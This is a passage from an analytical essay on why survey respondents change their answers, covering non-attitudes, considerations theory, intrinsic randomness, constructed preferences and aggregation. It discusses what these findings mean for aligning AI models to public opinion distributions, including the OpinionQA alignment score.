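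These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the questions cause most of the instability, because the same wording drew stable answers from some people and unstable answers from others. Correlations exaggerate such contrasts when one group holds more extreme views, as the knowledgeable group did, but the finding holds under other measures of stability. Some researchers, including Freeze and Montgomery (2015) in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, argue that the public's instability has been overstated.

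People with stable answers may not have thought harder than others. Some may care deeply about an issue and choose their party because of it. Others may learn their party's position and adopt it, perhaps only when an interviewer asks. Freeder and colleagues take no view on whether opinions shape the choice of party or the reverse, though they worry that much of the pattern comes from people following their party. A developer who kept only the stable answers to remove noise could end up training a model on party platforms.

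### Asking again within minutes

Panels that run for years also lose people between interviews, and those who remain may give more stable answers than those who leave. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) avoids this by asking the same question twice in one survey. In most of its surveys, respondents choose between two hypothetical political candidates, described in a table by attributes such as party, age, race, gender and education. They then make several similar choices between other pairs before seeing the original pair again.

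Hardly anything relevant can change in those few minutes. Respondents also seem not to notice the repetition. In an earlier study with this design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a question twice. In a recall test reported in a supplementary appendix, Jenke and King (2026) found that people who claimed to remember the pair were no better at recalling their choice than people who did not.

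Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0 per cent of respondents changed their answer. Jenke and King compare this with a 1948 study that asked voters in Elmira, New York, twice, a month apart, how they would vote. Because some respondents dropped out, the instability there could have been anywhere from 11 to 33 per cent, with a midpoint of 22. They take the match as a sign that instability has not fallen in 75 years of improvements to surveys. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 1948 range is wide and a real presidential vote is very different from a choice between invented candidates.

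The experiments on the causes of instability are more informative. Jenke and King took four questions from a major American election survey and fixed known faults, such as missing labels and a question that asked two things at once. Instability rose slightly for two questions and fell slightly for the other two, and none of the changes was statistically significant. They raised it only with wording far more confusing than anything in normal use, such as "Which candidate do you not dislike the most?"

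They also tested whether people change their answers because they have different things in mind each time. Some respondents saw the same additional question right before each showing of the pair, such as one suggesting that voters should prefer candidates of a certain age. If passing thoughts cause the instability, prompting the same thought both times should reduce it. The additional questions did influence the choices, and the one about age shifted the share who chose a given candidate by 11 percentage points on the first showing. But the share of people who changed their answer stayed about the same. A developer who standardised the wording and order of every question could therefore still get different answers from the same people.

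Indifference explains only part of the switching. People changed their choice more often when the two candidates were alike, but about one respondent in five still switched when the candidates differed on every attribute, including party.

### Randomness in the person

Jenke and King propose "intrinsic human stochasticity" as an explanation, and conclude that neither missing opinions nor bad questions are the main cause. They argue that people with real preferences still choose with some randomness because memory, attention and brain activity fluctuate. This takes up an older objection by Zaller and Feldman that "measurement error" was little more than a name for unexplained variation. Zaller and Feldman explain instability by the mix of reasons that people call to mind.

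Jenke and King looked for this randomness directly by telling people which option was probably better. In one survey, respondents learned that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice for them and the country, and Candidate B a one in four chance. They then voted for four separate offices on that information alone. The best policy is to choose A every time, which gives a 75 per cent chance of being right in each race, but 45 per cent of respondents did not do this. Across eight versions of the experiment, including some that checked whether people had understood the instructions, the figure ranged from 45 to 66 per cent.

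Many of these people seem to have been doing what psychologists call probability matching, which means choosing each option about as often as it is likely to be right. It is a poor strategy. Someone who chooses A three-quarters of the time will be right with probability

$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625,$$

compared with 0.75 for someone who always chooses A.

The experiment shows clearly that many people do not always pick the better option, but it is weaker evidence that they choose at random. A voter who chooses A for three offices and B for one may be deliberately hedging, and might divide the votes the same way every time. In one version, people could split ten votes between the candidates in a single election, and a seven–three split could also be deliberate.

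Some of the instability is avoidable. When respondents had only two seconds to choose between the candidates, about half changed their answer, as would be expected if they had tossed a coin. With six seconds, the figure fell to 26 per cent. In surveys without a time limit, it levelled off at about 22 per cent among people who took ten seconds or more. Instability was 13 percentage points higher among respondents who said they were very preoccupied with worries about money, health or relationships than among those who were not preoccupied at all.

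How often people change their answers also depends on the question. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, while 53 per cent gave a different answer to a long question about environmental regulation. But that question used a scale from 1 to 7, so moving from 4 to 5 counted as a change. Jenke and King attribute the differences to complexity, although their questions also vary in subject and number of options. Their advice to write simpler questions is sensible, but it is slightly at odds with their claim that flawed questions are not to blame.

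Jenke and King also gave the questions to 1,500 simulated respondents to check that bots had not infiltrated their surveys. They generated these respondents with Claude to resemble the human sample in age, education, party and other characteristics. The simulated respondents changed their answers much less often than the humans did, which suggests that a model can resemble a population in such characteristics and still be far more consistent than the people in it.

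The main limit on the 23 per cent figure is its reliance on hypothetical candidates. Respondents have no existing opinion of these candidates and must weigh half a dozen attributes on the spot, which is not much like reporting a long-held view on abortion. Jenke and King reply that the candidate question falls near the middle of the eleven they compared, both in how long people take and in how often they change their answers. The figure is still better evidence about quick comparisons between unfamiliar options than about settled political opinions. For AI this may be an advantage, since raters who choose between two chatbot responses also make quick comparisons, and people who repeatedly decide which of two patients should get a kidney also change some of their choices.

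### What a rate of 23 per cent could mean

Suppose that a person says yes with probability $p$ each time, and that each answer is independent of the last. The chance of a yes followed by a no is $p(1-p)$, and the chance of a no followed by a yes is the same. The probability that the two answers differ is therefore

$$2p(1-p).$$

The chance that a person answers differently the second time is zero if they always give the same answer, 50 per cent if they toss a coin each time, and 18 per cent if they say yes 90 per cent of the time. A population's instability is the average of this chance over everyone in it.

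Very different populations can have the same average instability. Suppose a public is evenly split on some question and has an instability of 23 per cent. It could be a leaning public, in which everyone has an opinion but expresses it only 87 per cent of the time, since $2 \times 0.87 \times 0.13$ is about 0.23. It could also be a divided public, in which 54 per cent of people never change their answer and 46 per cent toss a coin, since half of the coin tossers will give different answers on two occasions. This second case is Converse's black and white model.

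Asking a third time does not distinguish the two publics, because the predicted share of people who give the same answer all three times is 65.5 per cent in both. The predictions first differ when the question is asked a fourth time.

| Number of times asked | Same answer every time, if everyone chooses their own side 87% of the time | Same answer every time, if 46% toss coins and 54% never change |
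|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| 4 | 56.6% | 59.8% |
| 10 | 24% | 54% |

The tie at three askings arises because, when three yes-or-no answers are not all the same, exactly two of the three possible pairs disagree. The share of people who waver must therefore be one and a half times the instability between any two askings, or 34.5 per cent, whatever mixture of people produced it. Even at four askings, the gap is roughly the size of the margin of error in a survey of 1,000 people, which is about 3 percentage points.

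Converse's own test is limited because he had only three interviews. Someone who said yes in 1956 and no in 1958 has given one answer of each kind, and so has someone who said no and then yes. If each person has a fixed probability of saying yes, the order of the two answers doesn't indicate which way either person leans, so it can't predict what they will say in 1960. At least for plain yes-or-no answers, the correlation among switchers would be zero even if everyone leaned one way or the other. Converse's figure of .004 is good evidence that the switchers had not lastingly changed their minds, but it does not show that they had no opinion.

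Converse considered whether the people he called random might instead be perfectly torn between the two sides. He dismissed this as absurd because it would divide the public into people who were certain and people in exact conflict, with nobody in between. That division is implausible, but milder leanings would also give a zero correlation among the switchers. In his data, 13 in 20 people took the same side both times, so 35 per cent switched. In an evenly split public, this could mean that 70 per cent of people were answering at random, or that everyone chose the side they leaned towards 77 per cent of the time.

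A developer who collects opinions would need to treat the two publics differently. If everyone leans one way or the other, asking each person three times and taking the majority answer would identify their side about 95 per cent of the time, up from 87 per cent with a single question. If 46 per cent of people answer at random, the majority of their three answers is also random, and the developer would be recording opinions that those people do not have.

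## Interviews that ask for the reasons behind an answer

Interviewers can ask people what they were thinking when they switched sides, which a count of the switches cannot show. Zaller and Feldman did this in a 1987 national survey, which they also used to test a theory that most people have several reasons that favor different sides of an issue rather than a single opinion on it.

The political scientist Jennifer Hochschild held long conversations with 28 Americans about equality. One of them, Vincent Sartori, could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought that most rich people did not deserve their wealth, but he was also angry at welfare claimants who refused to work. A pollster who offered him two options would have got an answer, but might have got the other one a month later. It would be odd to say either that he had no opinion or that he had a fixed one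 that the question failed to capture.

### From reasons to answers

The theory has three axioms. The ambivalence axiom is that most people hold opposing considerations on most issues. The response axiom is that people answer a question by averaging the considerations in their minds at that moment. The accessibility axiom is that considerations come to mind partly by chance, but those a person has thought about recently are somewhat more likely to.

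Answers are unstable because chance affects which reasons come to mind, so a person may think of different ones on different days. Question order affects answers because recent thoughts come to mind more easily. Americans who had just said that Russia should admit American reporters had fairness in mind when they were asked whether the United States should admit communist reporters.

The theory also predicts that question order will affect the answers of people who are torn, but not those of people whose reasons all point the same way. Zaller and Feldman cite experiments by Tourangeau and colleagues that found this pattern. Among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and thought it important, earlier questions moved answers by an average of 19 percentage points, with a range from 4 to 36. Other people's answers did not move at all. This counts against Converse's claim that unstable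 answers are random, because random answers would not depend on earlier questions.

A small calculation shows how the theory works. Suppose that Ruth has four reasons for giving undocumented immigrants legal status and three against, all equally weighty and equally likely to come to mind. If she answers from a single reason, she says yes four times in seven, or 57 per cent of the time. If she thinks of three reasons and goes with the majority, she says yes whenever at least two of them are in favour, which has probability

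$$\frac{\binom{4}{2}\binom{3}{1}+\binom{4}{3}}{\binom{7}{3}}=\frac{18+4}{35}\approx 0.63.$$

If she thinks of all seven, she always says yes.

| Reasons that come to mind | Chance that Ruth says yes | Chance that two separate answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 49% |
| 3 | 63% | 47% |
| 5 | 71% | 41% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% |

Suppose the previous question has reminded Ruth of one of her reasons against, and she then thinks of two of her other reasons. She says yes only if both of these are in favour, which happens 40 per cent of the time. If the previous question had reminded her of a reason in favour instead, she would say yes 80 per cent of the time. Changing the question order could therefore produce a large gap in answers among people like Ruth, even though none of them has gained or lost a reason.

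More thought should make answers steadier, but the table shows that someone as evenly torn as Ruth would need a lot of it. A person with six reasons in favour and one against needs much less. They say yes 86 per cent of the time when they answer from one reason, and always when they answer from three, because at least two of the three must be in favour.

### What people had in mind

The 1987 survey was a pilot for the National Election Studies, a long-running series of American political surveys. Interviewers spoke to 457 people in May and to 360 of them again a month later. They asked whether the government should see to it that everyone has a job and a good standard of living, whether it should provide more services or spend less, and whether it should make special efforts to help black Americans.

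Each person was randomly assigned one of two forms and got the same one both times. Half answered each question in the usual way and then told the interviewer what they had been thinking as they answered. The other half were asked for their thoughts before answering. On the jobs question, for example, the interviewer read the question, asked what came to mind about the government ensuring a good standard of living, asked the same about letting people get ahead on their own, and then took an answer. People averaged 2.9 remarks per issue on the first form and 3.7 on the second. Trained coders noted which side each remark favoured, and three-quarters clearly favoured one side.

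Zaller and Feldman counted people as ambivalent on an issue if, at any point in the two interviews, they gave reasons on opposite sides, said they found the choice hard, or made a remark acknowledging both sides. Between 36 and 48 per cent of people met this standard on the usual form, depending on the issue, compared with about 75 per cent on the stop-and-think form.

The lower figures are probably too low, because people who have just given an answer mostly mention the reasons that led to it. But the higher figure may be too high, because the interviewer asked about each option in turn, which invited people to find something to say for both, and because one stray remark in two interviews was enough to count. The pilot gives good evidence that many people can see both sides of these issues, but weaker evidence that three-quarters of them feel pulled both ways when a pollster calls.

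A teacher is the clearest case of someone whose reasons changed. In May, the teacher strongly favoured more government services because schools were in crisis and needed money. In June, the same person wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher did not sound torn in either interview. Another respondent gave similar reasons for and against job guarantees in both interviews, but opposed them in the first and supported them in the second.

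People's reasons can also change while their answers stay the same. One man opposed job guarantees in both interviews, though in the first he worried about people who need help. In the second, he gave six reasons why people should get ahead on their own and none on the other side. A poll would record him as equally opposed both times.

People whose reasons all pointed one way switched sides less between interviews, as they should if considerations drive answers. On the usual form, 50 per cent of those whose reasons were evenly balanced took the same side on job guarantees in both interviews, compared with 91 per cent of those whose reasons all agreed. On the stop-and-think form, the figures were 63 and 88 per cent. Four other comparisons showed the same pattern, though one narrowly missed statistical significance and the groups with balanced reasons contained as few as seven people.

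However, some of this pattern could arise even if reasons had no influence on answers. People explaining an answer they have just given tend to defend it, so those who switch sides between May and June will tend to switch reasons too. The stop-and-think form avoids this problem because people gave their reasons before they answered. On that form, the correlation between reasons and answers within a single interview averaged about .40, compared with .70 on the usual form. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the difference to coding mistakes, and accept that such correlations do not prove that the reasons caused the answers.

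The reasons people gave in a single interview hardly predicted who would switch. Like the teacher, people with conflicting reasons mostly gave them in different interviews, and many seemed unaware of the conflict. A person who gives only one-sided reasons today may therefore give the opposite answer next month, with equally one-sided reasons.

### More thought did not steady the answers

Zaller and Feldman list 17 findings that their theory should explain, many of them already known when they wrote. Their prediction that the stop-and-think form would produce more reliable answers was new. They had designed the form partly to test this prediction, but the answers were not more reliable.

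Among the people who knew least about politics, the correlation between May and June answers on job guarantees was .68 on the usual form and .45 on the stop-and-think form. For aid to black Americans, it was .79 and .53. The best-informed people were less consistent on two issues after stopping to think and more consistent on the third. Most of these groups had only 30 to 60 members, so the individual figures are rough, but they show no sign of the general improvement the theory predicts.

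A second test gave partial support. When well-informed people stopped to think before answering, their answers fitted their general views on equality and self-reliance about twice as closely. Among less informed people, the fit was no better and may have been worse.

The comparison had a flaw that could explain some of this. Only the usual form offered people the option of saying they had no interest in the issue. Among the least informed, 38 per cent gave no opinion on the usual form, compared with 4 per cent on the stop-and-think form. The stop-and-think group therefore included many people who would otherwise have given no opinion, and who presumably had the least stable views. As a result, extra thought could appear to do harm even if it helped everyone a little.

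The other explanation is that thinking up reasons really disrupts some people's answers. The psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues had found that people report their attitudes less reliably after explaining them, especially when they know little about the subject. They argued that people asked for reasons mention thoughts that are easy to put into words and neglect their feelings. Zaller and Feldman add that less informed people seem to rely more on feelings in politics, so neglecting those feelings would disrupt their answers most. Zaller and Feldman admit they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. The flaw in the design would also produce the same pattern, so the pilot cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

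If Wilson is right, the failure is more serious for aligning AI to people's reasons than for the theory. People would still answer from whatever is in their minds, as the axioms say. But an interviewer who asked for their reasons would get a biased selection of them, and asking could change the answer.

Evidence on response times does not support the prediction either. If people thought of more reasons the longer they took, their answers should keep getting steadier, but in Jenke and King's surveys the answers stopped getting steadier after about ten seconds.

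### Doubts from 2012 and 2026

Zaller made the three axioms part of a larger theory in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* that also describes how people pick up considerations from political leaders. Twenty years later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) kept this core but gave up much of the theory around it.

Zaller still attributed much of the instability among less informed people to unresolved ambivalence. His example was a man who wants government services but hates paying for them. Near the April tax deadline, the man says services should be cut, but a few months later, after a news report about teachers losing their jobs, he says the opposite. Zaller therefore objected to statistical methods that treat all random variation in people's answers as measurement error and remove it, because they remove the ambivalence too.

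Zaller gave up the view that the opinions his theory explains best are important. By 2012, research by Gabriel Lenz had shown that party supporters readily adopt their leaders' positions in surveys but give those positions little weight when they vote. Zaller concluded that such opinions may be "more than non-attitudes, but less than real demands". He also thought he had neglected opinions that matter but hardly appear in polls. In 1963, President Kennedy believed voters would remove him if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls at the time did not show such a strong commitment. Interviews about reasons could also miss an opinion like this if events have not yet brought it to mind. Zaller did not believe he had fully explained the randomness in survey answers either.

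The most direct evidence against considerations as the main source of instability is the 2026 priming test by Jenke and King, in which people switched about as often when the same prompt came before both rounds of a question. This rules out a simple version of the theory, in which whatever a person has just heard decides the answer. It is weaker evidence against the version Zaller and Feldman proposed, because the prompt fixes only one reason and leaves the others to chance. Suppose again that Ruth answers from three reasons. Without a prompt, two of her answers differ 47 per cent of the time. If the prompt always brings to mind the same reason against legal status, they differ 48 per cent of the time, because she is now closer to an even split. If it always brings to mind the same reason in favour, they differ 32 per cent of the time. In a public where half the people are like Ruth and half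 lean equally far the other way, a prompt that always brought the same reason to mind would reduce instability from 47 to 40 per cent. The prompt about age moved choices by only 11 points, so it can't have worked on everyone, and the expected reduction would be smaller still.

Another of Jenke and King's experiments gives the theory more support. They tracked the eyes of 609 people who chose between the same two candidates twice, and measured how much the path of each person's gaze changed the second time. To find out how much of the difference came from the equipment, they also tested it by playing the same video of one person's eyes twice. Faulty tracking could account for at most about 40 per cent of the average difference. People whose gaze changed more were also more likely to change their answer. Someone who looks mainly at the candidates' parties the first time and at their ages the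 second has, in effect, sampled different reasons.

Jenke and King accept that a changing mix of considerations may be one source of the randomness they find in people's choices. They disagree with the theory about whether that randomness would remain if people had every relevant reason in mind. Their experiment with stated odds suggests it would, because people had no considerations to sample beyond the odds, though some may have been hedging.

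### Preferences that depend on how someone asks

In the considerations theory, people have reasons before the interview and form only the verdict when asked. Some psychologists argue that the way of asking also helps to create the preference. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of research on preferences that people construct when asked. Slovic borrows a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Achen's true attitudes fit the first umpire, who may misjudge a pitch that was already a ball or a strike. Slovic thinks the evidence favours the third umpire's view.

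His main evidence comes from gambling. In a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, players considered two bets. The safer one offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average:

$$\tfrac{11}{12}(12)-\tfrac{1}{12}(24)=9, \qquad \tfrac{2}{12}(79)-\tfrac{10}{12}(5)=9.$$

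When players had to choose between a safer bet and a long shot, they picked each about equally often. When they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88 per cent asked more for the long shot, including 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer bet.

Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to discredit the finding. They listed 13 objections, one of which was that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They designed new experiments to address these objections, and the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them, but only in markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and lost a lot of money when their choices were inconsistent, none of which happens in an opinion poll.

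Unlike random switching, the reversals have a cause. Naming a price in money draws attention to the amounts of money in the bet, so the long shot's large prize counts for more. When researchers replaced the cash with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent. A player could give the same two answers every day for a year, choosing the safer bet but putting a higher price on the long shot. Constructed preference therefore explains response effects well, but it does not by itself explain why people change their answers to an identical question.

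It is also uncertain how far the results apply to political opinions, because many people have a settled view on abortion, while few have one on an unfamiliar bet. The research still shows that two reasonable ways of asking can produce opposite rankings. Slovic does not treat the choice as the true preference and the price as the mistake.

### Answers that do more than report

All of these accounts treat respondents as trying to report a view. In *How We Do Things with Surveys*, Neblo, Minozzi and Green argue that answers are also speech acts, a term from philosophy for using words to do something, such as promise or insult. They compare Zaller's theory to an arcade claw machine that pulls one prize from a jumble, and object that people, unlike the machine, can decide what they want an answer to achieve.

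After Republican leaders criticised postal voting in 2020, some Republicans told pollsters they had voted in person, although official records showed they had voted by post. It is hard to see how a random sample of reasons could produce this. Some partisans also give a false answer that suits their side when asked which of two photographs shows more people. Other respondents give absurd answers for fun, which makes conspiracy theories look more popular than they are.

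Researchers disagree about whether partisans in such cases know the truth but answer in support of their side anyway, or are unsure and sincerely work out an answer from whatever party loyalty brings to mind. If they are unsure, the considerations theory can explain the result after all. Neblo and colleagues regard the answers as meaningful political behaviour either way. That is reasonable for someone who studies politics, but a developer who matched a model to these answers could end up with one that repeats false claims the respondents themselves do not believe.

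The two accounts can be hard to tell apart. A 1986 *New York Times* poll put President Reagan's approval among black Americans at 37 per cent, and a *Washington Post* poll soon afterwards put it at 23 per cent. The *Post* had used black interviewers, who told people the study was about black Americans' attitudes. Zaller and Feldman suggest that the interviewers and their introduction brought different considerations to mind. But people may equally have wanted to show solidarity or avoid disapproval, without changing their view of Reagan.

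Speech acts explain these gaps between polls better than they explain instability within one survey. A person who wants to support their party still has that motive ten minutes later, and should give the same answer. Some very stable answers may even be speech acts, since people who have learned their party's line can keep repeating it.

### What a changed answer could reveal

| Account | What a changed answer reveals | What should make answers steadier | Main difficulty |
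|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (Converse) | Nothing, because the person has no opinion | Forming an opinion | Many people who switch can give relevant reasons |
| True attitude (Achen) | A fixed opinion that the question measures badly | Clearer questions, or an average over several | The same question gets stable answers from some people and not from others |
| Considerations (Zaller and Feldman) | A new sample of the person's real reasons | Bringing more reasons to mind | Stopping to think did not help, and nor did a repeated prompt |
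| Chance in choosing (Jenke and King) | A real preference plus some randomness | More attention, up to a point | People may split their choices on purpose |
| Constructed preference (Slovic) | A preference that did not exist until someone asked | Always asking in the same way | People also change their answers to identical questions |
| Social act (Neblo and colleagues) | A change in what the person wanted to convey | The same audience and purpose | People switch within minutes, when neither has changed |

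More than one of these accounts can be true of the same public. Someone who gives an opinion on an invented law has no view of that law, though the answer may express something else. The teacher did have views, and drew on different ones in May and June. The considerations theory explains order effects and people like the teacher well, and it is the only account here that Zaller and Feldman's pilot tested by asking people what they were thinking. But its one new prediction about reliability failed, so it is safer to treat the theory as a description of the way many people answer than as a full explanation of why they switch.

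The theory's weakest point as a guide to people's real opinions is that almost anyone can produce a reason on request. Even the least politically aware people in the pilot averaged 2.3 remarks about job guarantees after the interviewer made them stop and think. They may have thought up some of those reasons during the interview, as they may have done with their answers. Zaller and Feldman argue that an opinion can be authentic even if the reasons behind it soon pass. That is true of what a person thinks in the moment, but a developer who wants an AI to act on someone's reasons over months or years needs those reasons to last. One way to check is to ask people for their reasons twice and see which ones they repeat. One opponent of job guarantees called them un-American in both May and June, but Zaller and Feldman published reasons from both interviews for only four respondents, which is too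 few to say how often reasons last even a month.

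## Whether instability cancels out in totals, and what matching a poll measures

A developer who wants a model to reflect a whole population may not mind if one person says yes in May and no in June, as long as someone else switches the other way and the total stays the same. Polls report totals, and developers mostly compare models with totals, so individual instability would hardly matter if it always cancelled out.

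### Steady totals from unsteady people

The best-known case for this view is *The Rational Public* (1992), in which the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argue that collective opinion is stable and coherent even though individual opinions fluctuate. An earlier paper, *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988), gives figures for 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had asked more than once in the same words since 1935. On 58 per cent of them, the percentages moved by less than 6 points, the rough threshold above which sampling error cannot easily explain a change. The other questions showed 556 changes of 6 points or more, nearly half of them under 10 points. Of the 173 questions that pollsters had asked often enough to reveal quick swings back and forth, only 31 showed any.

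These figures are compatible with Converse's panel, in which only about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice, because individual changes can largely cancel out in the total. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question twice and 230 of them (23 per cent, as in Jenke and King's surveys) change their answer. If nobody's underlying tendency has changed, a switch from yes to no is as likely as a switch from no to yes, so about 115 people should go each way. Chance would rarely make one of these groups more than 30 people larger than the other, so the share answering yes would usually move by less than 3 percentage points.

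Totals would also be steady if everybody answered by tossing a coin, but Page and Shapiro point out that every yes-or-no question would then split about 50-50, and many produce lopsided majorities. Opinion also changes for understandable reasons. For example, fewer Americans want to spend money on the space programme during a recession. This is a good argument against the whole public guessing, but it doesn't rule out that a large minority is.

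The theory of Zaller and Feldman suggests another reading of the same totals. If people answer from whichever considerations come to mind, a poll measures the balance of considerations in the public. Zaller later put this in a formula in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. The probability that a person gives the liberal answer is

$$\frac{L}{L+C},$$

where $L$ and $C$ are the numbers of liberal and conservative considerations available in that person's mind. The poll result is the average of these probabilities.

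Suppose everyone in a public were like Ruth, with four reasons for legal status and three against. If each person answered from a single reason, a poll would show 57 per cent in favour, which accurately measures the balance of their reasons. But a newspaper reporting that the other 43 per cent opposed legal status would be wrong about all of them, since everyone would say yes with all their reasons in mind. The poll would show the same result for a public in which 57 per cent had only reasons in favour and 43 per cent had only reasons against.

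### When the errors lean one way

Errors cancel only if they are independent, so that one person's error does not make the same error likelier in others, and if they do not tilt towards one side. A poll result is roughly

$$\text{share who hold the view} + b + \text{random error},$$

where $b$ is any tilt that affects the total. With 1,000 respondents the random error is usually under 3 percentage points, and with 100,000 it is usually under a third of a point. A larger sample does nothing to $b$.

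One source of tilt is the question's wording, which is the same for everyone. Page and Shapiro compared answers to identical questions, which is the right way to detect change, but any tilt from the wording would be present each time, so the comparison would not reveal it. Their evidence therefore shows that the public's answers to a given question are stable, but not that a different wording would have got similar answers.

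News coverage can also cause errors that add up instead of cancelling out, because millions of people hear the same story and it can mislead many of them in the same direction. Page and Shapiro found that statements by experts and commentators on television were associated with very large changes in collective opinion. They thought the public generally responded sensibly to what it heard, but they were much less confident in the information it received. They suspected American news of favouring nationalistic views and the party in power, citing the contrast between coverage of the Soviet Union shooting down a Korean airliner and coverage of the United States shooting down an Iranian one.

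People also differ in how much they know, and the political scientist Scott Althaus has tried to measure how this affects totals. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (Althaus 2003) reports Americans' scores on 18 factual questions, such as which party was more conservative, from a 1992 election survey. The best-informed quarter answered an average of 15.6 correctly and the worst-informed quarter 2.5. To estimate what opinion would look like without this gap, a researcher works out how opinion varies with knowledge among people of similar backgrounds, then recalculates the total with everyone's knowledge set to the highest level and their other characteristics unchanged.

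The result can differ from the poll even when uninformed people lean neither way. Suppose, for example, that half the public rents and half owns a home, and a poll asks about rent control. Among well-informed people, 80 per cent of renters and 30 per cent of owners favour it. Everyone else splits evenly. But only 20 per cent of renters are well informed, compared with 60 per cent of owners.

| | Share well informed | In favour in the poll | In favour if all were well informed |
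|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 20% | 56% | 80% |
| Owners | 60% | 38% | 30% |
| Whole public | 40% | 47% | 55% |

The poll shows a majority against rent control, but a majority would support it if everyone were fully informed. The uninformed answers are split evenly between the two sides, but they replace far more of the renters' support than of the owners' opposition. For errors to cancel out, they therefore have to be spread evenly across social groups as well as across the two answers.

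Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied this kind of simulation to policy questions from American surveys of 1988 and 1992, and found that polls often misrepresent the mix of voices in society because knowledge is low and uneven. Larry Bartels did something similar for votes in six presidential elections, and found that the average voter's probability of choosing a candidate was about 10 percentage points away from what it would have been with full information. Much of this difference cancelled out across the electorate, but sitting presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have among fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost 2 points better, which is enough to decide a close election.

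These estimates have a serious weakness: they don't follow anyone who actually learns more about politics. They compare people who know a lot about politics with similar people who know little, and assume that the second group would think like the first if they knew more. But well-informed renters may differ from other renters in ways the survey did not record, such as how much they care about politics. The test questions are also an odd measure of what someone needs to know about rent control, since a person can have a sensible view of it without knowing who the Speaker of the House is.

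Another objection is that people can do without the facts. They may take cues from politicians they trust, or revise their opinion when they read something and then forget what they read. Althaus replies that the evidence for this comes almost entirely from experiments on a few issues, and that there is even less evidence that these shortcuts lead people to the opinions they would hold if they knew more. His reply seems fair, but it leaves the size of the tilt uncertain. Freeder and colleagues' findings add to the doubt, because some of what well-informed people have learned is their own party's line.

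### Balanced errors still change the percentages

Suppose, however, that all the conditions hold and the errors are independent, balanced and evenly spread. The noise still distorts the distribution.

Take the public in which 46 per cent of people toss a coin and 54 per cent have a firm opinion, and suppose that 70 per cent of those with a firm opinion say yes. The poll result will be

$$0.54 \times 0.70 + 0.46 \times 0.50 \approx 0.61.$$

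People who answer as if tossing a coin cancel out in the sense that they add equally to both sides. But they are still counted in the total, so they pull each side's share towards 50 per cent.

Now suppose instead that everyone leans one way and picks their own side 87 per cent of the time. If a share $s$ of the public leans towards yes, a poll result of 61 per cent means that

$$0.87s + 0.13(1-s) = 0.61,$$

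which gives an $s$ of about 65 per cent.

A developer could therefore match any of three figures from the same dataset: the 61 per cent of answers that were yes, the 65 per cent of people who lean towards yes, or the 70 per cent of people with firm opinions whose opinion is yes. As before, asking everybody a second time would not show which kind of public gave these answers.

Althaus (2003), in *The Power of Noise*, makes the general point that adding random errors to people's true scores shifts both the percentages and the averages. The shift is easy to miss because balanced noise rarely changes which side is ahead. The Condorcet jury theorem, a related result from the eighteenth century, applies to questions with a right answer. If each voter independently has a 55 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost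 always. This is some reassurance to a politician who only needs to know what most people want, but much less to anyone pursuing distributional pluralism, which requires a model to match the sizes of the two sides.

The distortion is worse when there are more options. If 46 per cent of people choose at random among four answers, each answer gets at least 11.5 per cent of the responses, even one that nobody believes. A model that matched the poll would then give that answer more than one time in ten.

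Noise also makes changes in opinion look smaller. In the public with 46 per cent coin tossers, firm opinion would have to shift by 11 percentage points to move the poll by 6. Some of the stability that Page and Shapiro found could therefore come from the coin tossers.

A lopsided poll result limits how many respondents could have been guessing at random. Random guessers split evenly, so they can make up at most twice the share on the smaller side. In Morris's poll on immigration, 81 per cent of those with an opinion favoured the path to citizenship and 19 per cent opposed it, so at most 38 per cent of them could have been guessing at random. This check is useful only if guessers are equally likely to choose either side, and people who agree with whatever an interviewer proposes would not be.

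### How OpinionQA scores a match

Santurkar and colleagues compared models with the public by a formula that others still use. For a set of questions $Q$, the alignment between two distributions of answers, $D_1$ and $D_2$, is

$$A(D_1,D_2;Q)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W(D_1(q),D_2(q))}{N-1}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of answer options, not counting refusals, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. This is the least amount of moving it takes to turn one distribution into the other, if moving the whole distribution one option along costs 1. Dividing by $N-1$, the largest possible distance, keeps the score between 0 and 1, and 1 is a perfect match.

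The distance takes the order of the options into account. Suppose everyone says guns contribute "a great deal" to violence, on a scale of four answers that ends with "not at all". A model that always picks "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67, while one that always picks "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0. Under many other measures, the two models would count as equally wrong.

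On a yes-or-no question, the distance is the difference between the two proportions. Excluding those who were unsure, 49 per cent of respondents in Morris's poll favoured the "amnesty" and 81 per cent the "path to citizenship". A model that matched the first figure perfectly would score 1 on that question and about 0.68 against the other. But those questions describe different proposals, so a good model ought to answer them differently. Rugg's example is fairer because the decision seems to be the same under both wordings. A model that matched the 54 per cent who would forbid speeches against democracy would score 0.79 against the 75 per cent who would not allow them.

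The score also depends on which of the three targets the developer has in mind:

| Target | Share for yes | Score of a model that says yes 61% of the time | Score of a model that says yes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 61% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Sides people lean to | 65% | 0.96 | 0.85 |
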